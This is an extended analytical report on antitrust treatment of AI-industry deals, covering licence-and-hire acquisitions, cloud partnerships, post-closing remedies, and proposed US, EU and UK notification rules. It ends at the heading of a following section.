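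The opposite response is that rapid progress limits market power without the authority's intervention. If an open model matches the best closed one after about three months, any lead a company gains by acquiring a model will be gone long before a ten-month review ends, so the delay does customers little harm. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) describe investors' worry that if open models stay good enough at a fraction of the price, models could become a commodity and the frontier laboratories would lose their margins. They consider GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, both open, capable of many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's growth. Customers could then switch if a developer overcharged, which would discourage it from doing so.

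Open models have stayed within a few months of the leaders for a while. By Raschka's figures, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November 2026. If the leaders' advantage were compounding, one would expect the lag to grow, and it hasn't. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data to put the lag at about 4.4 months, and describes a gap that resets with every release cycle.

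But a constant lag in time becomes a bigger gap in ability when progress speeds up. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every seven months, a model three months behind handles tasks about three quarters as long as the leader's. If it doubles every 3.6 months, the figure is only 56%. Customers who need the best model, such as companies that use agents for long software projects, may not see a model three months behind as a substitute. For customers who won't use Chinese models, the closest alternative is about six months behind.

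The lag also doesn't measure developers' access to the inputs for the next model. A developer with a popular model can spend the revenue on computing power to train a successor. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, against $433 million in all of 2023 (You, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). Few followers can match that. If METR is right that AI now speeds up AI research, the companies with the best private models get a further advantage. The best evidence so far that these effects are not overwhelming is that the open models' lag has stayed steady.

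The argument for relying on rivals to catch up therefore holds reasonably well for a lead in models. It is much weaker for control over what developers need to build and sell models, and these deals differ a good deal in how much of each they transfer.

### What goes stale and what lasts

Trained models lose value fastest. Microsoft's licence to Inflection's models was worth much less by the time the CMA ruled than when it was signed, because better models were available. The same probably applies to Google's licence for Character.AI's models. Chip designs last longer, because a chip takes years to develop and bring into production. Nvidia had a product based on Groq's designs in full production about eight months after the deal. The software Poolside uses to build models should outlast any one model, though outsiders can't tell by how much.

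A team outlasts each model it builds and goes on to build the next. Ng and Stuart found that acquired employees of technology start-ups stayed for 1.75 years on average, long enough for METR's measure to double nearly six times. The effect on competition begins the day the engineers move, because their old company loses them and the buyer can put them to work.

Delay is therefore harmful in a licence-and-hire deal. The old model becomes outdated, but it matters least to the buyer. A company like Groq doesn't benefit when open models catch up either, because they don't supply it with chip designers. The argument that delay does little harm fits Inflection better, because its models were its main claim to be a competitor and were already falling behind.

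Computing contracts have the longest nominal terms, and Anthropic's with Amazon runs until 2036. How much such a contract restricts a developer depends on how fast its spending grows. Anthropic's $276 billion of commitments to three cloud providers would take about seven years to spend at its rate in the third quarter of 2026, but less than two if its spending kept growing fourfold a year. With that growth, the commitments wouldn't restrict Anthropic much, since it would soon need more computing power than it had promised to buy and could look for the rest elsewhere.

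Other developers may have more reason than Anthropic to worry about those contracts. Demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it, as Sevilla (2026) argues in *Is a compute crunch coming?*. During a shortage, a company that reserved capacity years ahead has computing power that a newcomer can't buy at any reasonable price, however good its engineers are. Poolside faced this problem when it missed its deadline and lost its cluster. Faster progress worsens the shortage by raising demand for chips.

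Distribution advantages also last. Google's default deals protected its position in search for more than a decade, through several generations of technology, which is presumably why Judge Mehta limited new deals to one year. Businesses that buy Claude through their existing cloud accounts can switch models more easily than they can switch cloud providers, so a provider may keep its customers even if Anthropic loses its lead.

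An authority loses less by waiting when it reviews a cloud partnership. A 15-month review of a ten-year contract leaves more than eight years in which a decision could still make a difference, and by then it is clearer which terms constrain the developer. But the companies may rewrite the terms during the review, as Microsoft and OpenAI did. It is therefore more useful to examine how long the contract lasts and who else can get computing capacity than which model was ahead when the investigation opened.

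Hugging Face has another kind of asset, the habits of millions of developers who look for models on its platform. Those habits should survive many changes in who leads the field, because the platform carries everyone's models. As far as competition is concerned, the Justice Department can take its time over that deal, because Nvidia can't close it in the meantime. But Hugging Face has to wait in a field where, on METR's trend, the best models will be able to handle tasks about five times as long by the end of an eight-month review.

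## Can an authority undo a deal that has closed?

American authorities can sue over an acquisition long after it has closed, because Section 7 has no deadline. In 1949 the Justice Department sued the chemical company du Pont over a 23% stake in General Motors that it had bought some thirty years earlier. The Supreme Court ruled for the government in 1957, and du Pont had to sell the shares.

A more recent case involved a technology deal that nobody had to report. Bazaarvoice, which made software for customer reviews on shopping sites, bought its main rival, PowerReviews, in 2012 for about $168 million. The Justice Department sued in January 2013 and won a year later. Bazaarvoice sold the PowerReviews business in 2014 for about $30 million and had to waive trade-secret restrictions on any of its employees the buyer hired. The department reversed the deal about two years after it closed, but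 PowerReviews was still a business that someone could buy.

### What late action can cost

Failing to file under the HSR Act is a separate offence, even if the deal harms nobody. The buyer and the seller can each owe up to $53,088 a day, according to eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts*. The maximum usually rises with inflation every January, but the White House budget office (OMB) cancelled the 2026 increase because a government shutdown had left it without price data for October 2025, according to its *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*.

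The largest HSR penalty so far is the $250 million that the private equity firm KKR agreed to pay in August 2026. Cooley's *DOJ Announces ‘Historic’ $250 Million Penalty for HSR Filing Violations* (2026) puts it at more than 20 times any earlier one. The Justice Department had accused KKR of violations in at least 16 deals during 2021 and 2022, including altering documents in eight filings and failing to file for two deals. It first sought more than $650 million. KKR said it had acted in good faith. The settlement is still a proposal, with a court deadline on 22 December, according to Robinson.

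Nvidia would owe far less than KKR if a court found that it should have reported the Groq deal. At $53,088 a day, the maximum for the 346 days from the announcement on 24 December 2025 to 5 December 2026 is about $18.4 million for each company, or roughly 0.1% of the $17 billion that Nvidia recorded for the deal. KKR's penalty was so large because it covered 16 deals, with a penalty of less than $16 million per deal on average.

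Settlements are often well below the maximum. In 2024 Edwards Lifesciences, which makes heart valves, bought the developer JC Medical for $115 million, just under the $119.5 million filing threshold at the time, plus later payments. It also invested $25 million in the seller, Genesis MedTech. The FTC added the $25 million to the $115 million, alleged that the companies had designed the deal to avoid a filing, and obtained a $12 million settlement in July 2026. Edwards' share was about $13,870 a day, roughly a quarter of the maximum, according to National Law Review's *FTC Settlement Signals Continued Scrutiny of HSR Avoidance* (2026). At that rate Nvidia would owe less than $5 million.

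Britain's CMA can order companies to keep two businesses separate while it investigates, and to reverse any integration already begun. The fine for breaching such an order can reach 5% of worldwide turnover. European fines also depend on the size of the company. The CMA fined Facebook £50.5 million in 2021 for breaching an order after it bought Giphy, a library of animated images. The CMA later made Facebook sell Giphy, which it did for $53 million. Facebook had reportedly paid $400 million.

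These orders work best on businesses that are still separate. The CMA opened its formal review of Inflection almost four months after Microsoft announced that it was hiring the team. Even an order in the first week might have achieved little. It could have made Microsoft run the former Inflection staff as a separate unit, but they would still have worked for Microsoft.

In the EU, companies that close a deal without the clearance it needs risk a fine of up to 10% of turnover. The Commission can also order them to dissolve the merger, and it can impose interim measures in the meantime. It first imposed such measures in October 2021, after Illumina had closed its purchase of Grail during the review. Illumina had to keep funding Grail, leave it under independent management and stay away from its confidential information. It was later fined €432 million. Illumina spun Grail off in June 2024,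 when the FTC was also pressing for a separation. That September the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had lacked jurisdiction, and the Commission withdrew its decisions, including the fine. Interim measures hold up only if the Commission has jurisdiction over the deal, and it had none over the Inflection deal.

If the buyer is dominant, national authorities in the EU can also treat a completed merger below the notification thresholds as a possible abuse of dominance. The Court of Justice held this in 2023, in a case brought by the French broadcasting company Towercast. This approach might work against a company in Nvidia's position, but no authority has tried it on a licence-and-hire deal.

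### Why a licence-and-hire deal resists reversal

Reuters reported that the Justice Department may fine Nvidia over the Groq deal but probably won't try to unwind it. Unwinding it would be difficult. If a judge cancelled Nvidia's licence, customers would lose a chip that is already in full production, and the engineers who moved could face trade-secret claims from Groq. A judge could also forbid Nvidia to employ those engineers, though they have broken no law. But courts don't order people to work for a particular company, so some would probably go to Google or OpenAI instead of returning to Groq.

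A court also cannot take back what Nvidia has learned. The people from Groq have worked alongside Nvidia's chip designers for most of a year. Even if they all left, their Nvidia colleagues would still know how the designs work and which approaches had failed.

Groq has only about a tenth of its former staff left to rebuild with. Its shareholders have already received most of their money, and a full reversal would mean recovering billions of dollars from them and from employees who have sold their shares. 许 lists Samsung, BlackRock and 1789 Capital, where Donald Trump Jr. is a partner, among Groq's investors, and reports that analysts think this makes the inquiry politically sensitive.

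An ordinary takeover is easier to undo. Meta completed its purchase of Manus, a Singapore-based start-up that makes AI agents, for about $2 billion in late December 2025. Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta's $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026) reports that in April 2026 China ordered the companies to unwind the deal, after a foreign-investment review rather than under merger law. They had several weeks to restore Manus's Chinese assets to their original state, according to The Next Web's *Meta prepares to unwind its $2 billion Manus acquisition after China's block*.

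Undoing the deal took longer than that. In June, The Next Web (2026) reported that the companies had split their operations and put up a data firewall, but some Manus features still connected to Meta's Ads Manager and Instagram. Nobody had settled how to reverse a sale after its investors had been paid. Former investors including Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG resolved this by buying Manus back for $2 billion, though Benchmark, once Manus's largest shareholder, did not take part, according to Caixin's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026). By September the company was independent again under its original founders, TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reports.

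An authority can undo a closed AI deal in less than nine months, at least when the buyer owns the whole company and the founders are willing to run it again. Manus could be sold again because there were shares to sell. Nvidia, by contrast, has a licence, some Groq shares it bought later and many employment contracts, and selling the shares would not return the engineers to Groq.

### Remedies that could still help

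An authority that cannot restore the old company may still be able to limit the damage, through a court order or a settlement.

**Licensing the technology to others** would do little if the order covered only Groq's original designs, since Groq can already license those to anyone. It would have to cover the improvements Nvidia has made with Groq's people, and probably some engineering help. OpenAI, which was talking to Groq before the deal, might then have found another chip company to build what it wanted. But a newcomer with Groq's designs would still have to sell against Nvidia. A 1956 settlement made the Bell telephone company license its existing patents for free. The economist Martin Watzinger and colleagues found that innovation rose for years afterwards, but not in telecommunications, where Bell could still shut out competitors.

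**Ending exclusivity** would have changed nothing at Groq, Inflection or Windsurf, whose licences were non-exclusive from the start. But if an authority had ended Microsoft's exclusive rights in 2023, OpenAI would have been free to sell its models through rival clouds almost three years sooner.

Unvested stock is the main thing tying Groq's engineers to Nvidia. An order **releasing staff from restrictions** could make Nvidia give engineers who leave for a competitor the shares that replaced their Groq shares, and waive trade-secret claims, as Bazaarvoice had to. Some might return to Groq or start something new. But the order would pay people to quit, which could break up the team behind a product that customers are now buying. Inflection might have benefited more from a longer version of Microsoft's promise to lend staff back, because the replacements needed someone to teach them.

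**Limits on information sharing** fit Scale AI best. Google reportedly left because it feared that Meta would learn its secrets. A rule barring Meta's staff from customer data, checked by an independent monitor, might have persuaded Google to stay if it had been in place when the deal was announced. It could not have covered what Alexandr Wang already knew when he moved to Meta. At Amazon, a similar rule could stop the people who run Anthropic's computing from passing information to those who build Amazon's own models. This would address a risk that Anthropic describes in its prospectus, and Amazon would not have to sell anything.

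**Advance notice of future deals** is already part of the Edwards settlement. For five years, Edwards must notify the FTC in writing before it takes an ownership interest in any company that has a competing valve on the US market or in clinical trials there. A similar order on Nvidia after its Groq deal, covering AI chips, would have missed Poolside, which makes models. It would also miss another deal like Groq's, because a licence and job offers give the buyer no ownership interest. An order that covered licences and group hiring at any AI developer would have required Nvidia to notify the Justice Department about Poolside before making offers to 109 people. Advance notice looks like the most useful remedy for licence-and-hire deals, because it applies before the team has left.

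### Partnerships are easier to change

A cloud partnership can change without anyone changing jobs. Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI changed twice while the CMA was looking at it, though the CMA ordered neither change. According to Macfarlanes, Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to the board of OpenAI's non-profit in December 2023 and gave it up in July 2024. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up most of its exclusivity over new computing capacity.

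Microsoft's decision to give up its observer seat is more likely than the computing change to have been a response to the investigation. Macfarlanes raises this possibility but does not insist on it. Microsoft lost little by giving up the seat, and authorities in Washington and Brussels were asking questions at the same time as the CMA. Microsoft said it did so because the new board had made good progress. The computing change has a simpler commercial explanation: OpenAI needed more capacity than it could get from one supplier.

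Microsoft and OpenAI's partnership kept loosening after the CMA closed its case in March 2025, which is rough evidence that the inquiry was not the main cause. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal that October, and in April 2026 it accepted a non-exclusive licence that runs until 2032. OpenAI can now serve all its products on any cloud, although they normally still launch first on Azure, according to OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*. Quartz (2026) links this last change to a dispute over a $50 billion agreement between OpenAI and Amazon, which had reportedly led Microsoft to consider suing both companies, though it never did (Directions on Microsoft, 2026).

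OpenAI's growing bargaining power therefore explains most of the changes better than the CMA's inquiry does, though the inquiry may have added to that power. In September 2024, while OpenAI was seeking looser terms, it sent the CMA its submission on Microsoft's leverage. A partner that can complain to a regulator can bargain harder, and Microsoft had a reason to make concessions before the CMA decided. Only the companies' internal documents could show how much this mattered.

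Loosening an AI developer's terms with one cloud provider can also make room for new terms with another. In February 2026, Amazon's cloud became the exclusive outside distributor of Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing teams of AI agents, and Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. If an authority had ended Microsoft's exclusivity in 2023, it would have needed a way to deal with Amazon's in 2026.

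### Does the threat of late action change later deals?

The largest buyers kept making deals after authorities began asking about earlier ones, which suggests they did not expect trouble after closing. News that the FTC was asking Amazon about Adept broke in July 2024, and Amazon made its Covariant deal the next month. Bloomberg reported in May 2025 that the Justice Department was examining Google's deal with Character.AI, and Google licensed Windsurf's technology and hired its leaders that July. Nvidia is the clearest case, because the department opened its Groq inquiry around the turn of the year and Nvidia still signed with Poolside in August 2026.

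The Poolside deal may also be the best evidence that the threat has some effect. Nvidia left the founders in place and put $1 billion into the company, which gave Poolside a much better claim to be a going concern than Groq had. Nvidia's lawyers may well have wanted that after months of questions about Groq. But Nvidia made 109 job offers, close to the number of people on Poolside's whole research and engineering staff, so if the inquiry changed the deal, it affected the deal's appearance more than what Nvidia got.

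Nvidia's decision to buy Hugging Face outright and submit to a full review is weaker evidence, since a licence would not have given it the platform's users. No company has publicly said that it abandoned or rewrote a licence-and-hire deal for fear of a later challenge. That isn't surprising, because a deal that lawyers talk a client out of leaves no public trace.

Fines alone probably will not deter the largest buyers. Even if the Groq dispute ran for five years, the maximum penalty would be about $97 million for each company, far less than Nvidia paid to have the team immediately.

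Penalties may influence the lawyers more. KKR said its outside law firms would reimburse it for the full $250 million, so firms that advise on filings now have a financial reason to recommend caution. They have less to fear from a licence-and-hire deal, because FTC staff have long held that a non-exclusive licence is not an asset, and it would be hard to blame a lawyer for relying on that view. The Edwards case is more worrying for them, because the FTC learned how that deal was put together while investigating another, and Nvidia is now handing over documents for both Groq and Hugging Face.

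## Which rule changes would bring these deals under review earlier?

FTC staff have said since at least 1999 that a non-exclusive licence needs no American merger filing. The FTC could change that view, and in March 2026 it began asking the public whether it should. Several EU governments have given their competition authorities power to call in deals below the usual thresholds. Britain is considering changes that could give its authority less discretion over which deals it reviews.

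### What the American agencies have asked

The FTC and the Justice Department have not yet proposed a rule. Their request for comment of 25 March 2026 describes licences combined with group hiring that leave a start-up intact but "not competitively viable". The FTC asks whether the current rules "adequately capture" such deals, and says that both the filing form and the rules on who must file might change. Only a change to the rules on who must file would have covered Nvidia's deal with Groq, because the form only determines what companies disclose once they have to file.

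The comment period closed on 26 May. A week earlier, the FTC had told an appeals court that it aimed to publish "any notice of proposed rulemaking" by the end of the year, according to DLA Piper's *Pre-2025 HSR rules to stay in place for now* (2026). That wording does not commit the agency to proposing a rule, and no proposal had appeared by early December.

After the FTC proposes a rule, DLA Piper expects at least 60 days for comments, then months or more than a year for the FTC to answer them and write a final rule, and usually another 30 to 60 days before it takes effect. The FTC proposed its last overhaul of the form in June 2023, and it took effect more than 19 months later, in February 2025. At that pace, a rule proposed on the last day of 2026 would apply from August 2028. A rule confined to licence-and-hire deals might take less time because there would be less to argue about.

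The FTC will have to amend its rules on at least one point anyway. A 2022 statute requires merging companies to report foreign subsidies, and the law firm Davis Polk (2026) notes that the agency had met that requirement through the form that the Texas court struck down. The FTC could address hiring at the same time or make only the required change.

Congress could amend the HSR Act to cover licences and group hiring explicitly. The recent bills that the Congressional Research Service lists would change what filers disclose, lengthen the first waiting period from 30 to 120 days, or alter how the Act counts purchases of homes, but none addresses licence-and-hire deals.

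### What the Texas judgment means for a new rule

On 12 February, Judge Jeremy Kernodle of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas threw out the expanded HSR form in his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026). The HSR Act lets the FTC demand information that is "necessary and appropriate" for deciding whether a deal may be illegal. Relying on a Supreme Court case about power-plant emissions and an appeals court case about GPS trackers on fishing boats, Kernodle concluded that the benefits of a new form must reasonably outweigh its costs.

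The FTC estimated that an average filing would take 105 hours instead of 37. At $583 an hour, the extra 68 hours came to $39,644 per filing, or about $139.3 million a year across 3,515 filings.

The FTC claimed that the new form would catch more illegal mergers and save its staff time. Its lawyers could not name one illegal merger in the old form's 46 years that the new one would have stopped. They called that test "insanely lofty", but Kernodle replied that the FTC had set it by claiming that harmful mergers were slipping through. The agency's main evidence was a study of hospital mergers that later raised prices, but it had sent Second Requests in those cases, so it had already flagged them under the old form. As for staff time, about 92% of reported deals need no further inquiry, and their filers would also have borne the new form's extra cost.

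The judgment makes little difference to the agencies' review of licence-and-hire deals. When the FTC argued that companies structure deals to avoid review, Kernodle replied that the new form would not fix that, because it left the reporting thresholds unchanged. The judgment matters more for ordinary takeovers of AI start-ups. According to the Congressional Research Service, the expanded form asked about people who could influence the merged company's decisions and about products that do not yet earn revenue. An AI start-up may have little besides such products.

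A rule on who must file would rest partly on other words in the Act, which let the FTC define its terms and make "such other rules as may be necessary and appropriate". The FTC used its rule-making powers for drug patents and won in court in 2015, but the judges deferred to the agency's reading of the statute, as courts then generally did. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024, in a case Kernodle cited. The FTC would now have to convince a judge that "assets" can include a team of engineers and a non-exclusive licence.

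A narrow rule should do much better on cost than the form did. If it produced 20 extra filings a year, each taking 37 hours, the paperwork would cost about $430,000 a year at the same hourly rate. But Kernodle followed the Supreme Court in counting any disadvantage as a cost, so a judge would also weigh the delay to the deals and to the people who want to change jobs.

The benefits would be harder to prove. The FTC could name large deals made without a filing, such as Inflection and Groq, but no court has found one of them illegal. If a judge asked for one harmful deal that the new rule would have stopped, the FTC might fail to name one, as it did when Kernodle asked. Even a finding against Nvidia for failing to file would not show that the deal harmed anyone. Kernodle's reasoning does not bind judges elsewhere, and the FTC has appealed, but opponents of a new rule could sue in Texas again.

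### Who wants more disclosure, and who objects

State attorneys general have argued for more disclosure. Although they can sue to block mergers under federal law, HSR filings go to the FTC and the Justice Department, not to them. Since 2025 Washington and Colorado have required some companies to send the state a copy of their federal filing, but this doesn't help when a deal has no federal filing. A state that learns of a licence-and-hire deal from the news will usually start its inquiry after the engineers have moved, so requiring federal filings for more deals would help the states too.

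Technology trade groups, the start-up advocacy group Engine and the think tank International Center for Law & Economics have raised objections. The trade group CCIA makes the most detailed legal argument in its *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2026). It argues that hiring people transfers no assets, that a non-exclusive licence transfers no ownership, and that if neither needs a filing on its own, the two together do not either. It prefers the term "hire-and-license-out" and describes the deals as a soft landing for struggling start-ups.

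The FTC's past practice supports CCIA's position on the licence. CCIA's point about workers is weaker. It relies on a section of the Clayton Act which says that human labour "is not a commodity or article of commerce". Congress wrote that section in 1914 to protect unions from antitrust suits, and it doesn't settle whether a buyer that takes over a trained team along with its technology has acquired part of a business. The argument about combinations relies on staff opinions about pairs of licences, with no workforce involved. The FTC could also withdraw those opinions, as it did with its advice on special dividends.

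CCIA also says that the agencies can already investigate under the Sherman Act and the anti-avoidance rule, and that two FTC studies found no systemic harm. One study covered more than 600 unreported purchases between 2010 and 2019, before these AI deals began, and the other was the staff report on cloud partnerships. Neither provides much evidence about licence-and-hire deals, and the agencies can use their existing powers only once they know about a deal.

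The trade association NetChoice is mainly concerned about start-up exits. In its *Comment for the Record*, Hedger (2026) cites a finding that 58% of American start-up founders hope to sell their company and only 17% hope to take it public. He argues that group hiring gives investors and staff another way to exit, and that a non-exclusive licence leaves the seller in the market. But a founder who sells the whole company for $650 million already has to file. Requiring a filing for a $650 million licence that comes with most of the staff would treat the two exits alike, so the founders' hopes are a weak argument against it.

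Hedger's procedural argument is stronger. He says the agencies cannot widen the duty to file by issuing a "clarification" and must go through formal rule-making with proper economic analysis. After the Texas judgment, anything less would be a large risk for them. He also concedes that convertible securities may deserve attention when the parties plainly use them to avoid the threshold while the buyer gains immediate control. That exception would not cover Amazon's notes in Anthropic, which give Amazon no such control.

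Engine worries more about what a filing contains. It says start-ups will find it slower and more expensive to sell if the next form keeps long written descriptions and heavy demands for documents. The agencies could meet much of this objection with a short form for licence-and-hire deals that asks for the contracts, the price and the number of people moving. NetChoice itself wants a short form for deals unlikely to harm competition.

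The most serious objection, made by CCIA, is that companies cannot apply a test based on whether a deal "functionally resembles" a purchase, or whether the people leaving are the "core" of the business. Companies need to know before closing whether they must file, but a start-up's future viability can only be predicted. The broader inquiry into a start-up's prospects that NAAG's article favours has this problem. Counting people and dollars avoids it, but Davis Polk (2026) warns that acquihires and non-exclusive licences are difficult to define without also covering many ordinary transactions.

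### Writing a test and trying it out

Suppose the FTC adopted this rule. A company must notify if, within any 12 months, it

- takes a licence, exclusive or not, from another company for more than $133.9 million, and
- hires at least half of that company's technical staff.

The dollar figure is the minimum size at which a US acquisition can require a merger filing in 2026. The threshold of half the staff is a guess at the point where losing employees amounts to losing the business.

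| Case | Licence | Technical staff hired | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | $650 million | Almost the whole development team | Must file |
| Nvidia and Groq | $17 billion or $20 billion | Probably at least 80% | Must file |
| Nvidia and Poolside | $6 billion | Up to about 95%, if everyone accepts | Must file once about 58 people have joined |
| A large company recruits 15 of a rival's 100 engineers | None | 15% | No filing |

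About 90% of Groq's staff reportedly moved, but the reports don't give a separate figure for engineers. Even if engineers made up only half the company and everyone who stayed was an engineer, 80% of the engineers would have moved. The Poolside figure compares Nvidia's 109 offers with an engineering and research staff of fewer than 115. The test doesn't consider whether founders move, so Poolside keeping all three of its founders makes no difference.

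The rule therefore gets all four cases right on paper, but it would trigger review much too late, because hires can't be counted until they have been made. Nvidia could sign with Poolside and pay the fee, and not know it had to file until the 58th engineer started work. To bring the review forward, the FTC would have to count job offers, or the number of staff expected to move under the contract, and require a filing before the buyer pays or hires anyone.

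A test that requires both a licence and the transfer of half the staff would probably miss Google's deal with Character.AI, since most of the staff stayed, and Amazon's deal with Covariant, which moved about a quarter of the people. It would also miss Meta's investment in Scale AI, which involved no reported licence. The share of staff who move is a poor measure when a few researchers account for most of the value.

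A buyer could also stay under the thresholds by, for instance, leaving some of the hiring until the 13th month or moving part of the licence fee into the engineers' pay. It could persuade the start-up to reclassify staff or spin off a division before the count. Poolside spun out its data-centre business about seven months before its deal with Nvidia. If the FTC counted staff as of a year earlier, the total would include the data-centre workers, but Nvidia would avoid filing only if Poolside had more than 218 technical staff at that time.

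The FTC's rule against avoidance would help enforce a numerical trigger for hiring. With Groq, the Justice Department's difficulty is that a licence and hiring may not amount to a reportable deal, even if one disregards the legal form. With a numerical trigger, a buyer that hired 49% of the staff and planned to hire the others later would be avoiding a clear duty to file. Investigators would still need documents showing the plan.

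The rule would wrongly cover some hires that follow a start-up's failure. For example, a start-up with 12 engineers might sell a car maker a five-year licence to its design software for $150 million, then run out of money eight months later and lay everybody off. If the car maker hired seven of the engineers to keep the software working, the rule would apply, because the licence is large and the seven are 58% of the technical staff. The unemployed engineers would have to wait at least 30 days to start work while two federal agencies reviewed the deal.

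Lowering the share to a quarter would cover the Covariant deal, but it would make such accidents more common, because three hires at the same start-up would then be enough to meet the threshold. A minimum of, say, 20 people would prevent most of these accidents, but it would also miss very small teams, which can matter a great deal in AI.

The mistake in the car maker's case comes from treating any licence as a sign of a takeover. A better sign is a payment tied to the hiring, such as the one Inflection and its shareholders received for waiving their claims. The first condition could therefore read: "pays the company or its shareholders more than $133.9 million under an agreement that provides for hiring its staff or waives claims over it". This wording covers such payments whether they are labelled as licence fees, waiver fees or something else, and excludes the car maker's earlier contract.

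With that wording, the FTC could lower the staff threshold to a fifth without catching ordinary recruitment, however many people moved. Amazon's deal with Covariant would then qualify if Amazon paid enough, and the Character.AI deal would qualify if the people who left made up at least a fifth of its technical staff. Buyers would respond by leaving hiring out of the written agreement, though both sides would be taking a risk if the start-up gave up its claims on the strength of an unwritten promise.

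Companies could apply this test before closing, which answers part of CCIA's objection. After the filing, the agencies would have the contracts and could consider the broader question of whether the start-up can still compete. A deal covered by the rule would not necessarily be harmful. Britain's CMA cleared the Inflection deal, and CCIA itself quotes the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief as saying that the division approved 99.5% of the mergers submitted to it in fiscal 2025. CCIA uses the figure to argue that most filings are a wasted expense, but it also means that a company with a harmless deal has little to fear from filing beyond the paperwork and the wait.

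The waiting period is the hardest part to justify, because in a licence-and-hire deal it stops people from taking new jobs, whereas in an ordinary merger the companies stay separate and their staff keep working. Thirty days may be tolerable, but a Second Request would extend the wait to about ten months on recent averages. The FTC, which opposes non-compete clauses, would then in effect have imposed a temporary one on engineers who never agreed to it.

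One option is to make the buyer wait before it pays the company and uses the licence, but leave each engineer free to resign and join the buyer in the meantime. Most of the team might still go, but few start-ups would let them leave before being paid, and few buyers would want them without protection from trade-secret claims. The other option is to require notice without a waiting period, which would be easier on the workers. The FTC could still seek a court order if a deal looked dangerous, though it would have little time to prepare its case.

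### Europe: early warning, with gaps

Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, the European Commission must already be told about planned mergers in the digital sector by the companies it designates as "gatekeepers", such as Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. These companies must report a deal before it closes, even if it falls below every size threshold. They made 36 such reports in 2025, more than double the number in 2024.

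Such a report doesn't delay the deal. The Commission passes the information to national authorities, which can then ask it to take the case. The duty also applies only to concentrations as EU merger law defines them. A gatekeeper that thinks it is only recruiting, as Microsoft told the CMA it was, will conclude that it has nothing to report. And Nvidia, which made the two largest deals of this kind, is not a gatekeeper.

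Since the Illumina–Grail judgment, EU member states can refer to the Commission only deals that they could review themselves. This makes call-in powers, which let national authorities review deals below their usual thresholds, much more important. Denmark, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovenia and Sweden are among the states that have them, and the French and Dutch authorities have argued for the same power. Germany and Austria instead use a threshold based on the price of the deal, but this did not bring the Inflection deal under review.

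The conditions for using national powers vary by country. Italy's authority can demand a notification up to six months after closing if the deal poses a concrete risk to competition in Italy and the companies have large enough national sales or combined worldwide sales above €5 billion. Nvidia or Microsoft would meet the worldwide figure alone, so a deal would qualify on size even if the start-up had very little revenue. The authority would find it harder to show a risk to competition in Italy if the deal involved a chip designer with few customers there.

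European authorities published a joint statement on the use of call-in powers in June 2026. Shared practice may make these powers more predictable, but authorities can use them only in states whose parliaments have granted them. Companies can also fairly complain that they cannot know in advance which of several authorities will choose to review a deal, whereas they can work out whether it meets a sales threshold. American companies would face similar uncertainty if the FTC adopted a viability test.

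Once a deal that needs no notification becomes known to a member state, the state has 15 working days to ask the Commission to review it. The request can delay the deal only if it has not yet closed. In the best case, a gatekeeper reports a deal promptly, a state with a call-in power refers it within three weeks, and the parties have to wait to close. If the buyer isn't a gatekeeper or doesn't consider the deal a concentration, the authorities start from news reports, as they did with Inflection.

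The merger guidelines that the Commission adopted in December 2026 do not close these gaps, because they govern only how it judges a deal, not which deals it can review. They replace guidelines from 2004 and 2008 and apply to mergers notified after 1 January 2027, according to EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026). They include the new guidance on killer acquisitions and an "Innovation Shield", which is meant to reassure start-ups and investors that harmless deals involving research projects or innovative young companies will go through.

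The title of the April draft, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the assessment of mergers under Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2026), already shows that limit. The 2008 Jurisdictional Notice, listed on the European Commission's *Mergers Notices and Guidelines* page, covers what counts as a concentration. Revising that notice would do more to bring licence-and-hire deals under review. The Commission could add what it said about Inflection, that a team and a non-exclusive licence together can transfer a business. Gatekeepers could then no longer claim not to know that such a deal was reportable.

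A new notice would need no legislation, but it could be challenged, because the EU's courts have final authority to interpret the Merger Regulation. It also wouldn't change the sales thresholds. Unless EU governments and the European Parliament amended the regulation, the Commission would still review a deal involving a company like Inflection, with few European customers, only if a member state referred it.

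### Britain: pressure for narrower tests

British law already reaches further than American or EU law. In January 2026 the government began consulting on changes to the material influence and share-of-supply tests so that companies can better predict which deals the CMA can review. The current tests remain in force until Parliament amends the Enterprise Act.

The CMA needed both tests to review Inflection, since it reached the 25% share only by counting visits to ChatGPT's website as Microsoft's. The Enterprise Act lets the CMA measure supply by value, cost, price, quantity, capacity, number of workers or "some other criterion, of whatever nature". If Parliament deleted that last option, companies could more easily predict whether a deal would meet the share test. But the CMA would then have to argue that a website visit is a "quantity" of something supplied, and it might have no better figure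 for free chatbots.

The newer hybrid test would limit the effect of changing the share-of-supply test, because a company as large as Microsoft or Google could meet the hybrid test through an established product. The changes would therefore matter most for buyers with no dominant product in Britain, whose deals probably cause the least concern.

For cloud partnerships, the material influence test matters more, because the CMA has not found that any investor in them has a higher level of control. Putting the CMA's existing guidance into the statute would change little. Limiting the test to votes, board seats and similar formal rights would end most of the CMA's interest in these partnerships, because an investor's influence in them is more likely to come from computing and distribution contracts.

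Britain requires powerful digital firms to report some mergers, but this duty would not cover a licence and a set of job offers like those at Character.AI or Windsurf, because Google bought no reported stake in either company. In October 2025 the CMA gave Google and Apple the status that triggers the duty. They must report when their holding in a company with a British connection reaches 15%, 25% or more than 50% of the shares or votes, if they pay at least £25 million, and then wait five working days before closing. Google held 13.4% of Anthropic when Anthropic listed in November 2026, so a further purchase could bring it within the rule.

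## Can competition law limit concentration in frontier AI?

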